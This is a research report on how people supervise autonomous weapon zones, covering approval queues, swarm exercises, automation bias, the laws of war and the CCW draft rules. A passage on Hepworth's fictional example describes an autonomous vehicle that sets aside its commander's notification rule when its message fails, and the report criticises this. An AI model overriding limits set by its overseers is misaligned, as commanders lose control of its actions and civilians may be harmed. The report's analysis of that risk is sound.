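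The formula fits independent robots better than swarms because it assumes that every robot adds its own interactions. In a swarm, one order may send thirty drones to search a valley, and a thirty-first needs no order of its own, though it may add work if the drones get in one another's way. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, point out that the limit varies with the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour, so a universal figure is impractical. For a commander with several zones, counting decisions is more useful than counting drones, because thirty drones that need one decision an hour take less attention than three that need one every five minutes.

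Workload also depends on what the operator was doing just before. Hunt and colleagues showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated swarms of 4 to 24 drones. One drone disappeared in each clip, and viewers had to name its colour and rate how hard they had worked. They tended to report a higher workload after the number of drones had fallen slightly than after it had stayed the same. If this also holds for zones, closing one of several may not immediately reduce the supervisor's workload. But watching coloured drones for a few seconds is very different from approving attacks, and Hunt and colleagues expect real operators to spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

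### Waiting for approval

In a hypothetical example, weapons in several zones need one reviewer's approval before each attack. Each zone sends a request every four minutes on average, and a review takes 30 seconds on average. The calculation assumes that requests arrive at random times and that review times vary at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The reviewer handles requests in the order they arrive, and the zones keep sending them no matter how many are waiting.

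Let λ be the number of requests that arrive per minute and μ the number the reviewer can complete per minute. The reviewer is busy λ/μ of the time, and the average wait before a review begins is λ ÷ (μ × (μ − λ)) minutes. Six zones together send 1.5 requests a minute, and the reviewer can complete two. The reviewer is therefore busy 75% of the time, and the average wait is 1.5 ÷ (2 × 0.5), or 1.5 minutes.

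| Zones | Reviewer busy | Average wait | Requests that wait more than three minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 10 seconds | 0.3% |
| 4 | 50% | 30 seconds | 2.5% |
| 6 | 75% | 1.5 minutes | 17% |
| 7 | 87.5% | 3.5 minutes | 41% |
| 8 | 100% | Grows without limit | Rises towards 100% |

The seventh zone adds two minutes to the average wait, and the eighth makes the queue grow without limit. Yet the fan-out formula gives eight as the number of zones one person can manage. Each zone needs 30 seconds of attention every four minutes and can be left alone for the other three and a half minutes, so the calculation is 3.5 ÷ 0.5 + 1 = 8. One person could manage eight zones if requests arrived in strict rotation and every review took exactly 30 seconds. When requests arrive at random, the reviewer is sometimes idle and can't use that time to review requests that haven't arrived yet.

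Real requests would probably bunch together even more, since a convoy driving through three zones may trigger requests from all of them within minutes. Waits would then be longer than the table shows. If each zone could have only one request pending at a time, the queue could never exceed eight requests, but the weapons would spend more time circling.

A request also becomes outdated while it waits for review. At 60 kilometres an hour, a truck travels 3.5 kilometres in three and a half minutes, more than half the width of a keypad at 48 degrees north. The picture sent with the request may show the truck alone on the road, but the truck may be in a village by the time the reviewer approves the attack.

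With a human on the loop, the same delay weakens oversight instead of postponing attacks. Suppose the weapons attack unless someone stops them within a minute, and the reviewer still reviews every case, one at a time. With six zones, 45% of the attacks would go ahead before the reviewer had begun to look at them.

### From approving attacks to approving zones

A commander who wants to keep eight zones open can shorten the queue in several ways. The table applies the same assumptions about random timing to each.

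| Arrangement for eight zones | Reviewers busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, 30 seconds per attack | 100% | Grows without limit |
| One reviewer, 15 seconds per attack | 50% | 15 seconds |
| Two reviewers sharing one queue, 30 seconds per attack | 50% | 10 seconds |
| One reviewer, with software passing on one request in four | 25% | 10 seconds |
| One reviewer, two minutes per zone every half hour | 53% | 2.3 minutes |

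A second reviewer solves the problem without reducing the attention each attack gets, but armed forces have been trying to do this work with fewer people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, software that helps identify targets. With twenty people, the corps performed about as well as a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000.

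Halving the review time requires no extra staff, but it leaves the reviewer less time to notice that a target is a farm vehicle. Software that sends the reviewer only doubtful cases helps only if those cases include its mistakes. Grosvenor and colleagues warn that a learned model can be wrong with high confidence in conditions not covered by its training. A model that mistook snow-covered vans for missile launchers might approve them all as targets without sending any to the reviewer.

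In the last arrangement, a reviewer approves zones instead of individual attacks. Eight zones would produce about 60 attack requests in half an hour, which would take 30 minutes to review. Reviewing the eight zones takes 16 minutes, or two minutes each. In that time the reviewer can check a zone's boundary, time window and target profile, and look at recent pictures of the area. The reviewer does not see the seven or eight vehicles that the weapons in that zone may later attack.

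A force could end up approving whole zones instead of individual attacks without deciding that individual approval was unnecessary. A commander might open a seventh zone because six had gone well, find that targets were escaping before each attack could be approved, and switch to approving zones to avoid the delay.

### DARPA's swarm exercises

The best field evidence on one person's capacity comes from OFFSET, the DARPA programme that tested swarms of small drones and ground robots in military training towns. One team designed its system for a single operator and up to 250 vehicles, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023). *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which covers another system, discusses whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

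Adams, Hamell and Walker studied the people who commanded the 250-vehicle system at the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Their paper, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), concludes that one person can.

The commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed a model of the town, and gave orders such as surveying a particular building. The commander could pick the vehicles for a task or let software choose suitable ones nearby. Much of each mission followed a plan the team had written beforehand, and the commander started its phases one by one. In an article from Oregon State University, Adams compared the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments to it.

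Sensors recorded each commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, along with the noise in the room. An algorithm used these readings to estimate overall workload every five seconds, and a score of 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload. The commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue about every ten minutes.

Over 12 shifts, 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates, about 3%, fell in the overload range. The share was much higher at busy times. On a day when important visitors were watching, the commander tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible, and 16% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes showed overload.

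The longest unbroken overload of the exercise lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, long enough for the six zones in the queue example to send about six requests. It happened on another day, while the communications network kept failing and the team was trying to work with 30 simulated vehicles, so a large number of robots did not cause it.

The commanders' comments also suggest that they could manage general orders but found it a strain to deal with vehicles one by one. One commander felt "red lined" when the software's choice of vehicles was unreliable. In one shift, this commander had to pick out simulated drones from real ones in the launch area, where a mistake could have endangered the safety crew. At another point, the commander kept giving orders while position reports were running at least half a minute late, and described this as "flying blind".

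In the last session, two commanders divided their part of the town between them. One found the work easier, but the other felt busier, partly because it was hard to tell whose orders had caused an event near the boundary.

Adams and colleagues show that one trained person can direct a large swarm through a complex mission, but their two commanders were unusually well prepared, having helped to develop the system and used it for three to eight hours a week. Other people changed batteries, watched for hazards and told the commander which tactics to issue. On the main days the swarm had 81 to 93 real vehicles, so the totals above 100 under one commander include simulated ones. In the largest session, two commanders shared 140 real vehicles. The headset had no eye tracker, so the visual workload figures came from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft.

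None of the commanders made a real lethal decision. Printed codes that the drones' cameras could easily read represented enemy fighters, civilians and explosives, and the software looked up what each code meant, so nobody had to judge whether a blurred figure was carrying a rifle or a spade. The drones "neutralised" an enemy over Bluetooth. Adams and colleagues give no error rate for the commanders' decisions.

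The team had tried live video at earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor and bandwidth was limited. Adams and colleagues expect even a few video feeds to increase the workload. Someone who approves attacks would need pictures of the targets, so the exercise doesn't show how many kill boxes one person could safely supervise.

### Automation bias

A reviewer with plenty of time may still approve a bad request because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. This bias can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to overlook a danger because the system has given no alert.

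In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet identified a target in a hypothetical military task, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers compared the results with those of 702 members of the public from nine countries, similar to the cadets in age and education, who had taken the same test earlier. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and to its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

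This is the most direct recent evidence on future officers, and it is encouraging. But the cadets had volunteered, typically finished the survey in 12 minutes, and had nothing at stake beyond a tiny course bonus for completing it. They did not face the fatigue and workload of someone three hours into a shift with six requests waiting. Kahn and colleagues think military education helps, but acknowledge that their study can't prove it.

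*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of earlier research, counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker or absent in studies where experts did a task from their own work. Skilled reviewers who care about the result may therefore do better than many laboratory studies suggest.

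Accurate software can make the problem worse, however. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If one request in 200 is wrong, a reviewer who covers six zones and handles 90 requests an hour sees a wrong one about every two and a quarter hours, after approving about 199 sound ones. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had learned from its training to trust the system.

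Distrust of an automated system can also lead to deaths. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### Control or command

These limits have led to a dispute over what supervision should mean. The usual demand is for "meaningful human control", which *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) defines as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system's actions and can intervene. According to the paper, most definitions include a trained and well-informed operator, the time and means to intervene, a predictable system, and clear accountability. A reviewer whose queue is growing without limit does not have enough time,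 even if the screen shows an "approve" button for every attack.

Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing this standard with "meaningful human command", a phrase they take from Devitt's *Meaningful human command* (2023). Devitt borrowed the idea from medicine, where patients can record in advance which treatments they would accept if they became unable to decide. In Devitt's scheme, commanders would likewise authorise a set of actions before an operation. They would first study the weapon's behaviour in simulations, slowed down for fast systems and sped up for slow ones, so that they could think carefully while they had time.

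Hepworth and colleagues base their version, published in April 2026, on mission command, which means telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and letting them work out how. A machine would receive the commander's intent and limits and act within them. Hepworth and colleagues argue that constant supervision slows autonomous systems and depends on radio links that an enemy can jam. They add that armies already assign responsibility through command. In an ordinary kill box, the commander similarly opens the area and leaves individual attacks to the crews.

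Their fictional example also shows the main weakness of the idea. A commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in an autonomous vehicle. If a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. A fallen tree blocks the track, and a detour would add 7%. The vehicle asks for guidance, but its message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour. The commander learns of this partway through and approves. Hepworth and colleagues present the vehicle's decision as what one would expect of a good human subordinate.

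The story ends well because the software weighed the commander's aims correctly. If it had weighed them wrongly, the commander would have been just as unaware. A person who sets the intent may not notice that a machine has misapplied it until after an attack, when it may be too late to correct the mistake. In the Swarm Forge trial, commanders could reject the attack on the white pickups because they received the drones' proposals beforehand. If they had just stated their intent and then lost contact, they might have learned about the pickups only after the drones had destroyed them.

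Hepworth and colleagues would rely on testing, certification, training and limits on the machine's behaviour to prevent such errors. They acknowledge that researchers have not yet defined, let alone measured, a machine's understanding of a commander's intent.

In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review of drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) cites research that associates passive monitoring with poorer awareness and less readiness to intervene. A commander who has delegated the work may therefore be slow to take it back. Longo also criticises nominal human control, in which a person may approve the system's decisions without scrutiny and later take the blame for failures that designers and institutions helped to cause.

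Approving every attack is therefore not always stricter than command in advance. A reviewer who gets through 90 requests an hour may exercise less judgement than a commander who spends 20 minutes studying one zone. It matters more whether someone would notice a mistake in time to act on it. Command in advance is easier to justify for an empty valley, with a 20-minute window and a cap of two attacks, than for a town where weapons may circle for hours.

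It would also be safer if the software could not relax the commander's limits. The vehicle in the story treated the 5% rule as one it could set aside to serve the mission. A weapon's software could be free to choose the route and search pattern, but it would have to keep to the geofence, end time and cap on attacks, whatever it inferred about the commander's wishes. Some targets would escape as a result. The commander could still be wrong about who was in the zone, but the weapon could not respond to a lost link by enlarging the zone.

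## What the laws of war require when one order covers several zones

A commander who approves zones in advance must still comply with international humanitarian law, and many of its rules apply to each "attack", not to each zone or order. If the corps commander signs one order that opens five zones to autonomous weapons for six hours, whether that order is lawful depends partly on how many attacks it contains.

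### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The principle of distinction allows attacks on combatants and military objectives but not on civilians, unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting. It also protects anyone who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets two conditions for an object to be a military objective. Its nature, location, purpose or use must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank is a military objective by nature. A civilian lorry becomes one by use while it carries soldiers to the front, but does not remain one permanently.

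The principle of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Commanders have to judge this before the attack, using the information reasonably available to them, so the number of civilians actually killed does not by itself determine whether the attack was lawful.

Precautions are the steps that make these judgements possible. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets, and must choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones.

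| Article of Protocol I | Content | Matching customary rule | Effect on an order for five zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49(1) | Defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence | None of its own | Sets the unit for the other rules, but without a start or end point |
| 51(4) | Bans indiscriminate attacks | 11–12 | Weapons in every zone need a specific military objective |
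| 51(5)(a) | Bans bombardment that treats separate objectives among civilians as one | 13 | A town with several targets is not one target |
| 51(5)(b) | Bans disproportionate attacks | 14 | Staff weigh harm and advantage for each attack |
| 52(2) | Defines military objectives | 8 | A truck's status may change during the six hours |
| 57(2)(a) | Requires verification and a careful choice of weapons | 16–18 | Staff need current information about all five zones |
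| 57(2)(b) | Requires attackers to cancel or suspend unlawful attacks | 19 | Someone has to learn of changes and be able to act on them |

The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey are among the states that have not ratified the protocol. They are still bound by customary law, which develops from practices that states follow and accept as a legal duty. The rule numbers in the table come from a study of customary law by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The US government has criticised that study's methods but accepts that distinction and proportionality bind its forces.

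### When an attack begins and ends

A 2021 SIPRI study of autonomous weapons and the law examined the missing start and end points of an attack. On one approach, an attack begins when it directly endangers someone. That could be when the weapon selects a vehicle, or as early as its activation, because from then on everyone in the zone is at risk. On the other, an attack begins with the act that sets the violence in motion. An international agreement on landmines applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment someone places a mine, and the nearest equivalent for an autonomous weapon is activation. A weapon activated far away that starts searching only when it reaches its zone might be an exception.

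An attack might end when the weapon shuts down, runs out of munitions or stops searching. SIPRI adds that it can be hard to tell a new attack from one that has resumed after a pause, for example when a user changes the target profile. This matters because a new attack presumably requires a new legal assessment, while a resumed one may not.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (October 2025), the ICRC treats each selection and engagement of a particular person or object as a separate attack, even if the weapon strikes several times at once. It holds that all of these attacks begin at activation, because people must make the legal assessments and the user has no further part in selecting targets once the weapon is active.

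On this view, when activating the weapons, the commander must be satisfied that every strike they might make will be lawful, anywhere in the five zones and at any time in the six hours, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. The commander doesn't have to approve each strike as it happens. The ICRC considers this possible only under strict limits. For example, it says that activating a weapon set to attack a type of troop carrier would be an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it.

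### One order, five zones, six hours

Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, proposes in *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024) that engagements close together in time and space be grouped as one attack. He argues that if every shot counted as an attack, the law would rule out autonomous weapons altogether, while treating each activation as one attack would allow machines to fight at length on a single assessment.

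The Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests* (2024) illustrates Kwik's method of counting attacks with an example. A commander activates a weapon at noon against a tank platoon, and it fires seven shots at four tanks. At 15:00 the same weapon fires six shots at four tanks guarding a city's main routes. There are 13 attacks if each shot counts as one, or eight if each target does, but Kwik's method gives five. The institute doesn't explain that figure in its summary, but it would fit one attack on the platoon and four on the tanks guarding the routes, if those tanks stood at separate places.

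The order for five zones can be counted in the same ways. Suppose the weapons find 12 vehicles in seven groups and fire 20 shots at them.

| What counts as one attack | Number of attacks | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The whole order | 1 | One assessment covers five places and six hours |
| Each zone | 5 | Staff weigh each place separately, but not each change during the six hours |
| Each group of vehicles, close in time and place | 7 | The duty to verify or cancel arises again with each group |
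| Each vehicle | 12 | The commander must foresee every possible target before activation |
| Each shot | 20 | Someone would have to assess every shot, so the weapons could not be autonomous |

Whether the order counts as one attack or several can decide whether a strike is lawful. Suppose staff expect the weapons to destroy 12 ammunition trucks across four zones with no civilians in them. In a fifth zone, they expect the weapons to destroy one more truck and kill the four civilians who live in the house beside it. If the order is one attack, the commander weighs the four deaths against 13 trucks and might decide that the harm is not excessive. If the strike in the fifth zone is a separate attack, the commander has to weigh the same four deaths against one truck.

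A broad definition of an attack lets attackers use the advantage gained in one place to excuse harm in another. Ten states, including the United Kingdom, France and Germany, have stated that they assess military advantage from an attack "as a whole", not from its isolated parts. The ICRC accepts that related strikes can be considered together, as when several weapons attack different radars in one air defence system, but says that an attack as a whole must still be a finite event. Five zones opened along one supply route to stop one assault might meet this test, but one commander's approval wouldn't be enough for five unrelated zones to meet it.

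Splitting an operation into small attacks can also hide harm. If weapons destroy a fuel tanker on one of five roads out of a town, drivers can take another road. If they destroy a tanker on each of the five, ambulances may be unable to reach the hospital. Attackers must consider indirect harm they can reasonably foresee, so whoever assesses one zone needs to know what the force plans to do in the other four.

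### Several targets in one town

Article 51(5)(a) prohibits an attacker from bombarding a city, town, village or similar concentration of civilians as if it were a single military objective when it contains several clearly separate ones. If three rocket launchers stand in different districts of a town, the corps can attack each launcher but can't treat the town as the target.

It is unsettled how far this limits autonomous weapons. SIPRI asks whether a user may send one weapon against several distinct targets in the same mission without further authorisation, or only if the targets form part of a larger, coherent objective. A weapon that searches the whole town but strikes only the launchers is not bombarding the town in the ordinary sense. But if staff approve "the town" as one target, with one estimate of civilian harm, they make the mistake the article was written to prevent. They would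 avoid it by assessing each district separately, even if one order covers them all.

The article doesn't apply to a forest or desert that has no concentration of civilians. The other rules still apply, so a shepherd in an otherwise empty zone has the same protection from direct attack as a civilian in a town.

### The families who arrive at ten o'clock

The following case is invented. At 07:50 a reconnaissance drone finds nobody in the southernmost of the five zones, and at 08:00 the order opens all five until 14:00. The weapons are to attack supply trucks. At 10:00 about 40 people who have fled fighting elsewhere reach a farm in the southern zone. They have nine vehicles, two of them lorries of the same make as the enemy's trucks.

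At 10:05 an aid organisation phones the corps's civilian liaison office. The duty officer writes down the report but doesn't pass it to the coordinator who tracks the zones. At 10:12 a swarm in the northern zone runs out of targets. Its software sends six weapons to the southern zone, where two others have crashed. The move needs no approval, but the coordinator sees a notice of it. At 10:20 one of the six destroys a lorry at the farm.

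The weapon worked as designed, because the lorry matched its target profile. The 08:00 assessment may also have been sound, depending on whether the commander could reasonably have foreseen the families' arrival. If the corps was attacking the next town and the only road out ran past the farm, staff should have expected people on it and set a shorter window or left the zone closed. If the families came from an unexpected direction, the commander is not legally at fault for failing to foresee their arrival.

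The definition of an attack also affects who had a duty to act. If the attack began at activation, it was already under way when the families drove in, and the duty to cancel or suspend it applied as soon as their presence became apparent. If it began only when the weapon selected the lorry, there was no attack to cancel at 10:05, and by 10:20 no person was involved in the decision. This is a good practical reason to prefer the ICRC's starting point.

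The move between zones weakens any claim that the 08:00 assessment was still enough. The six weapons stopped searching one zone and started searching another, which under one of SIPRI's approaches ends one attack and begins a new one. If the coordinator had approved the move, that approval would have been a decision to attack and would have required a check on the southern zone. The last picture was almost two and a half hours old. Because the software made the move by itself, the corps commander should have allowed for that possibility at 08:00.

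| Person | Knew at 10:12 | Could have stopped the attack | Might have to answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corps commander | That the zone was empty at 07:50 | Yes, by closing the zone, if told of the report | A six-hour window, and letting swarms change zones without a check |
| Liaison duty officer | That families were at the farm | Only by alerting the coordinator | Failing to pass on the report |
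| Zone coordinator | That the swarm was on its way | Yes, over a working link | Not asking for a newer picture |
| Software developers | Nothing about that morning | No | Hiding or failing to test how the swarm changes zones |

The information the corps needed was spread among its members, and no one person had all of it. The ICRC holds that those responsible for an attack must do everything feasible to obtain timely information until its launch and, where they can, during it. It would be hard to argue that a telephone message within the same headquarters was not feasible. The same kind of failure preceded the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown.

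If the swarm had lost its link at 10:10, nobody could have stopped it. States disagree about whether that would make its use unlawful. SIPRI reports that some infer from the duty to cancel attacks that such weapons must be supervised. Others reply that this would cast doubt on many ordinary missiles, which nobody can recall after launch, and that the law requires only feasible precautions. The comparison works for a missile that flies for a few minutes towards a target someone has chosen, but it is much weaker for weapons that search for six hours. The ICRC argues that attackers may not use a weapon's speed or design to excuse the lack of a precaution if another available weapon would have allowed that precaution.

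### Who answers for the strike

A criminal conviction might be difficult in this case. Under the protocol, wilfully making civilians the object of attack is a war crime, but nobody here intended to hit the families. Commanders can also be liable for crimes they fail to prevent or punish, but that doctrine concerns human subordinates. Each person's mistake may be too small for a criminal charge, although a duty officer who ignored a report could still face military discipline.

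The state has fewer ways to avoid responsibility. Article 91 of the protocol makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. Pacholska, a legal scholar at the Asser Institute, argued in 2022 that military artificial intelligence may complicate individual responsibility but raises no unique issues for state responsibility. A claimant would still have to show that the strike broke the law, which may be impossible without records.

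For the farm, investigators would need the 07:50 pictures, the order, the target profile and the software version. They would also need to know when the aid organisation called, when the swarm changed zones and when the notice reached the coordinator. Some of this information might be stored only on the weapon that exploded, unless headquarters also records each zone's status and each reassignment.

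In *A Human-Centric Framework*, Brennan Deveraux (2026), a strategist at the US Army War College, proposes set procedures for reporting and investigating unintended attacks, investigators with technical expertise, and possibly a database of mishaps like the one for aviation safety. A database could show that weapons in different zones had failed in the same way, which separate investigations might treat as unrelated accidents. But Deveraux also expects many strikes deep in enemy territory to go unobserved. There would be no report to investigate unless someone later flew over the site or victims' families found a way to complain.

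### Whether being in a zone can make someone a target

An area of land can be a military objective. A hill that commands a road may qualify because of its location, and artillery may fire at it to stop the enemy from using it. SIPRI reports that some states go further and presume that any person or object in a defined area of heavy fighting is a legitimate target. It says people sometimes call these areas "kill boxes", although in American doctrine a kill box doesn't change anyone's legal status.

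A person's presence in a zone can be evidence that they are a fighter. Someone who crawls towards a military position at night, in an area that residents left weeks ago, is more likely to be one than someone at a market. But under Article 51, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and walking into a zone does not count as taking part. Article 50 adds that in case of doubt, attackers must treat a person as a civilian. People who stay after a warning to leave, or return for food, are still civilians.

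In March 2024 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz published accounts by Israeli officers and soldiers of "kill zones" around military positions in Gaza, where troops allegedly shot people for entering. In April 2025 Breaking the Silence, an organisation of Israeli veterans, published soldiers' testimony about similar practices in the strip of land that Israel had cleared along Gaza's border. The Israeli military says that it follows international law and does not target civilians, and that Hamas fighters operate among civilians and in civilian clothes.

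Most of the soldiers spoke anonymously, and outsiders cannot easily check what orders they received. If commanders ordered troops to shoot anyone who crossed a line, the military's point about civilian clothes would not justify it. Such clothes make identification harder, but a person whose status is in doubt is presumed to be a civilian. The military's reply would be stronger if troops had fired because of what particular people were doing.

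In all these accounts, soldiers and their commanders chose to shoot, so the accounts are not evidence of how autonomous weapons behave. They are relevant because an autonomous weapon could apply the same rule automatically. With a geofence and a target profile that matches any human shape, it would attack everyone in the zone, including children whom a soldier might hesitate to shoot.

The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It argues that a target profile can't account for all the ways people surrender or become helpless, and that a soldier putting down a rifle may look to a sensor like one about to raise it. It adds that using such weapons in swarms could amount to denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

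In 2025 the ICRC could still describe its proposed ban as grounded in present practice, because armed forces were using autonomous weapons against objects. In the updated March edition of *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC warns that the limits on where and against what forces use these weapons are loosening. In June 2026 New Scientist published Kokhanovskyy's account of the 2024 "Terminator mode" test against Russian soldiers, which Sari discusses in *Autonomous Lethal Drones* as a test for the law of armed conflict. If the account is accurate, one force had moved from targeting objects to targeting people more than a year before the ICRC's paper appeared.

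### The Red Cross and Deveraux on human control

Deveraux thinks the debate focuses too much on the last moments before a strike. In his view, "human beings are always in control" of autonomous weapons, because people design the weapons, give them missions, and decide when and where to use them. If trained staff have planned a lawful attack and an authorised commander has approved it, he argues, they have exercised enough judgement, as they would before firing artillery.

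One of Deveraux's hypothetical missions is close to the order for five zones. A headquarters watches a few areas with its own sensors and sends autonomous weapons to others to search for command posts or long-range rocket launchers. The weapons might look for tents with heavy radio emissions or for the distinctive shape of a rocket pod. Deveraux calls these arrangements "kill-box adaptations" and would base the authority for them on existing procedures. Planners could limit the search to suspected enemy areas and fixed times.

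The ICRC agrees that people must set these limits and remain responsible for the result. The disagreement is over whether this is enough when the commander can't know what will trigger each strike. The ICRC would limit such weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature, keep the weapons away from civilians, and require that people can supervise and deactivate them. *Defending the Boundary* (Brehm, 2017), a study for the Geneva Academy, goes further and calls for active human control over every attack, either continuous or at frequent intervals, with limits of time and space for each one.

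Deveraux's best answer is that war has never offered this much certainty. Gunners can't see everyone near where a shell will land, and a naval mine may sit for months before it explodes. He accepts that planned attacks where civilians may be present demand a high level of certainty, but thinks troops who are about to be overrun can act on less. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) defends autonomous weapons on related grounds, arguing that critics misunderstand the principle of distinction and define the weapons too broadly. Read literally, the ICRC's demand that "any and all possible strikes" be lawful would rule out almost any weapon that can malfunction. The ICRC limits the demand to reasonably foreseeable changes, which makes it more realistic but leaves room to argue about what a commander should have foreseen.

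The ICRC's best answer is that being responsible for a weapon is not the same as controlling what it does. The corps commander chose the place, the time and the type of target, and was in control in Deveraux's sense when the lorry exploded. That control helps to establish who is responsible for the strike, but it did not update the 08:00 assessment. The artillery comparison is also limited because a shell lands within minutes near a point that someone selected.

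Deveraux also suggests that, to cut an enemy supply route, operators could let loitering munitions attack whenever three or more vehicles travel together, or when they identify a bulk fuel carrier. The families on their way to the farm were travelling in nine vehicles, so they would have met the first condition. He assumes that the enemy must use the route to move ammunition and fuel, but civilians may have to use it too. For a different mission, he suggests attacking only armoured or tracked vehicles, which is much easier to defend and close to what the ICRC wants.

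Both sides could accept some missions, such as a search for air defence radars in an empty desert. The hard cases are long missions against ordinary vehicles in places that civilians can reach. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) applies the duty to verify targets to autonomous weapons.

A force could keep the single order for the five zones but let each zone lapse unless someone looked at new pictures and renewed it every half hour. Over six hours that makes 60 checks, counting the first for each zone, or two hours' work at two minutes each. These checks would not have prevented the strike on the farm if the families had driven in just after the southern zone's 10:00 check. To prevent the strike in that case, the software would also have had to wait for a new check before sending the swarm across the boundary.

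## National and international rules on area, duration and number of attacks

No treaty limits how large a zone for autonomous weapons may be, how long it may stay open or how many attacks the weapons may make there. Some national policies set such limits, and diplomats in Geneva have drafted others that have no legal force.

### The American directive

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe and an area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator before continuing. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). That version mentioned only the timeframe, and the 2023 revision added the area.

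The directive gives no figures for time or area. A commander may intend 20 minutes in one keypad or six hours in five zones, and a weapon that keeps to either order complies. The clause addresses weapons that stray from their orders, but it doesn't prevent an order from being too broad. It also doesn't cap the number of attacks or require a working radio link. A weapon that has lost contact may therefore carry on within the intended time and area.

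The Pentagon is revising the directive. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the defense secretary 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The 90 days ended on 3 September. The government had not published a new version by late September, according to Tan (2026) in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's summary of Washington Post reporting.

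Russia and Turkey have described less specific policies at the Geneva talks. In September 2026, Russia's delegate accepted that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law but wanted each state to choose the form of that control, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate says that references to human control should not mean constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Neither delegate proposed a limit on area or time in these statements.

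### The draft of December 2025

The talks take place under the CCW, in a Group of Governmental Experts. From 2024 to 2026 the group had to draft elements of an "instrument" without deciding whether that instrument would be a treaty. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, sets out the wording on which the group had provisionally agreed. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.)

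Under this draft, lawful use requires human judgement and control suited to the context, which states should ensure through five measures, 7.A to 7.E. The first concerns the chain of command and legal assessment by a person, and the other four are directly relevant to zones.

Under Measure 7.B, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that the weapons can undertake autonomously, so that the people responsible can anticipate and control the effects. The group's 2023 report had already called for limits on target types, duration and scope, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Adding the number of engagements is useful because a hundred weapons can do a great deal of damage in one keypad in ten minutes.

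Under 7.C, a weapon should not be able to significantly change its mission parameters, including through machine learning during the mission, without human intervention. The draft doesn't list these parameters, but for the corps's loitering weapons they would presumably include the geofence, end time, target profile and cap on attacks.

Under Measure 7.D, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapons in time "and/or" that the weapons can destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. A weapon with no communications link could therefore meet the measure with a self-destruct timer, even though no one could deactivate it if civilians entered its zone hours before the timer ran out.

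Under 7.E, states should keep the weapons within a "defined perimeter" and use them only against "military objects", to make harm to civilians less likely. The draft doesn't define "military objects". The usual legal term is "military objective", which covers soldiers as well as things, so "military objects" might rule out attacks on people, as the ICRC wants, and perhaps on civilian lorries that an army is using.

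All five measures are things that states "should" do. The draft's prohibitions are stricter. One bans the use of these weapons if people cannot anticipate and limit an attack's effects as the law requires. If that ban became binding, a force that released weapons over a town for six hours might break it. The breach would be using weapons whose effects people could not anticipate and limit, and a missing perimeter would only be evidence of that.

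### What became of the clauses in September

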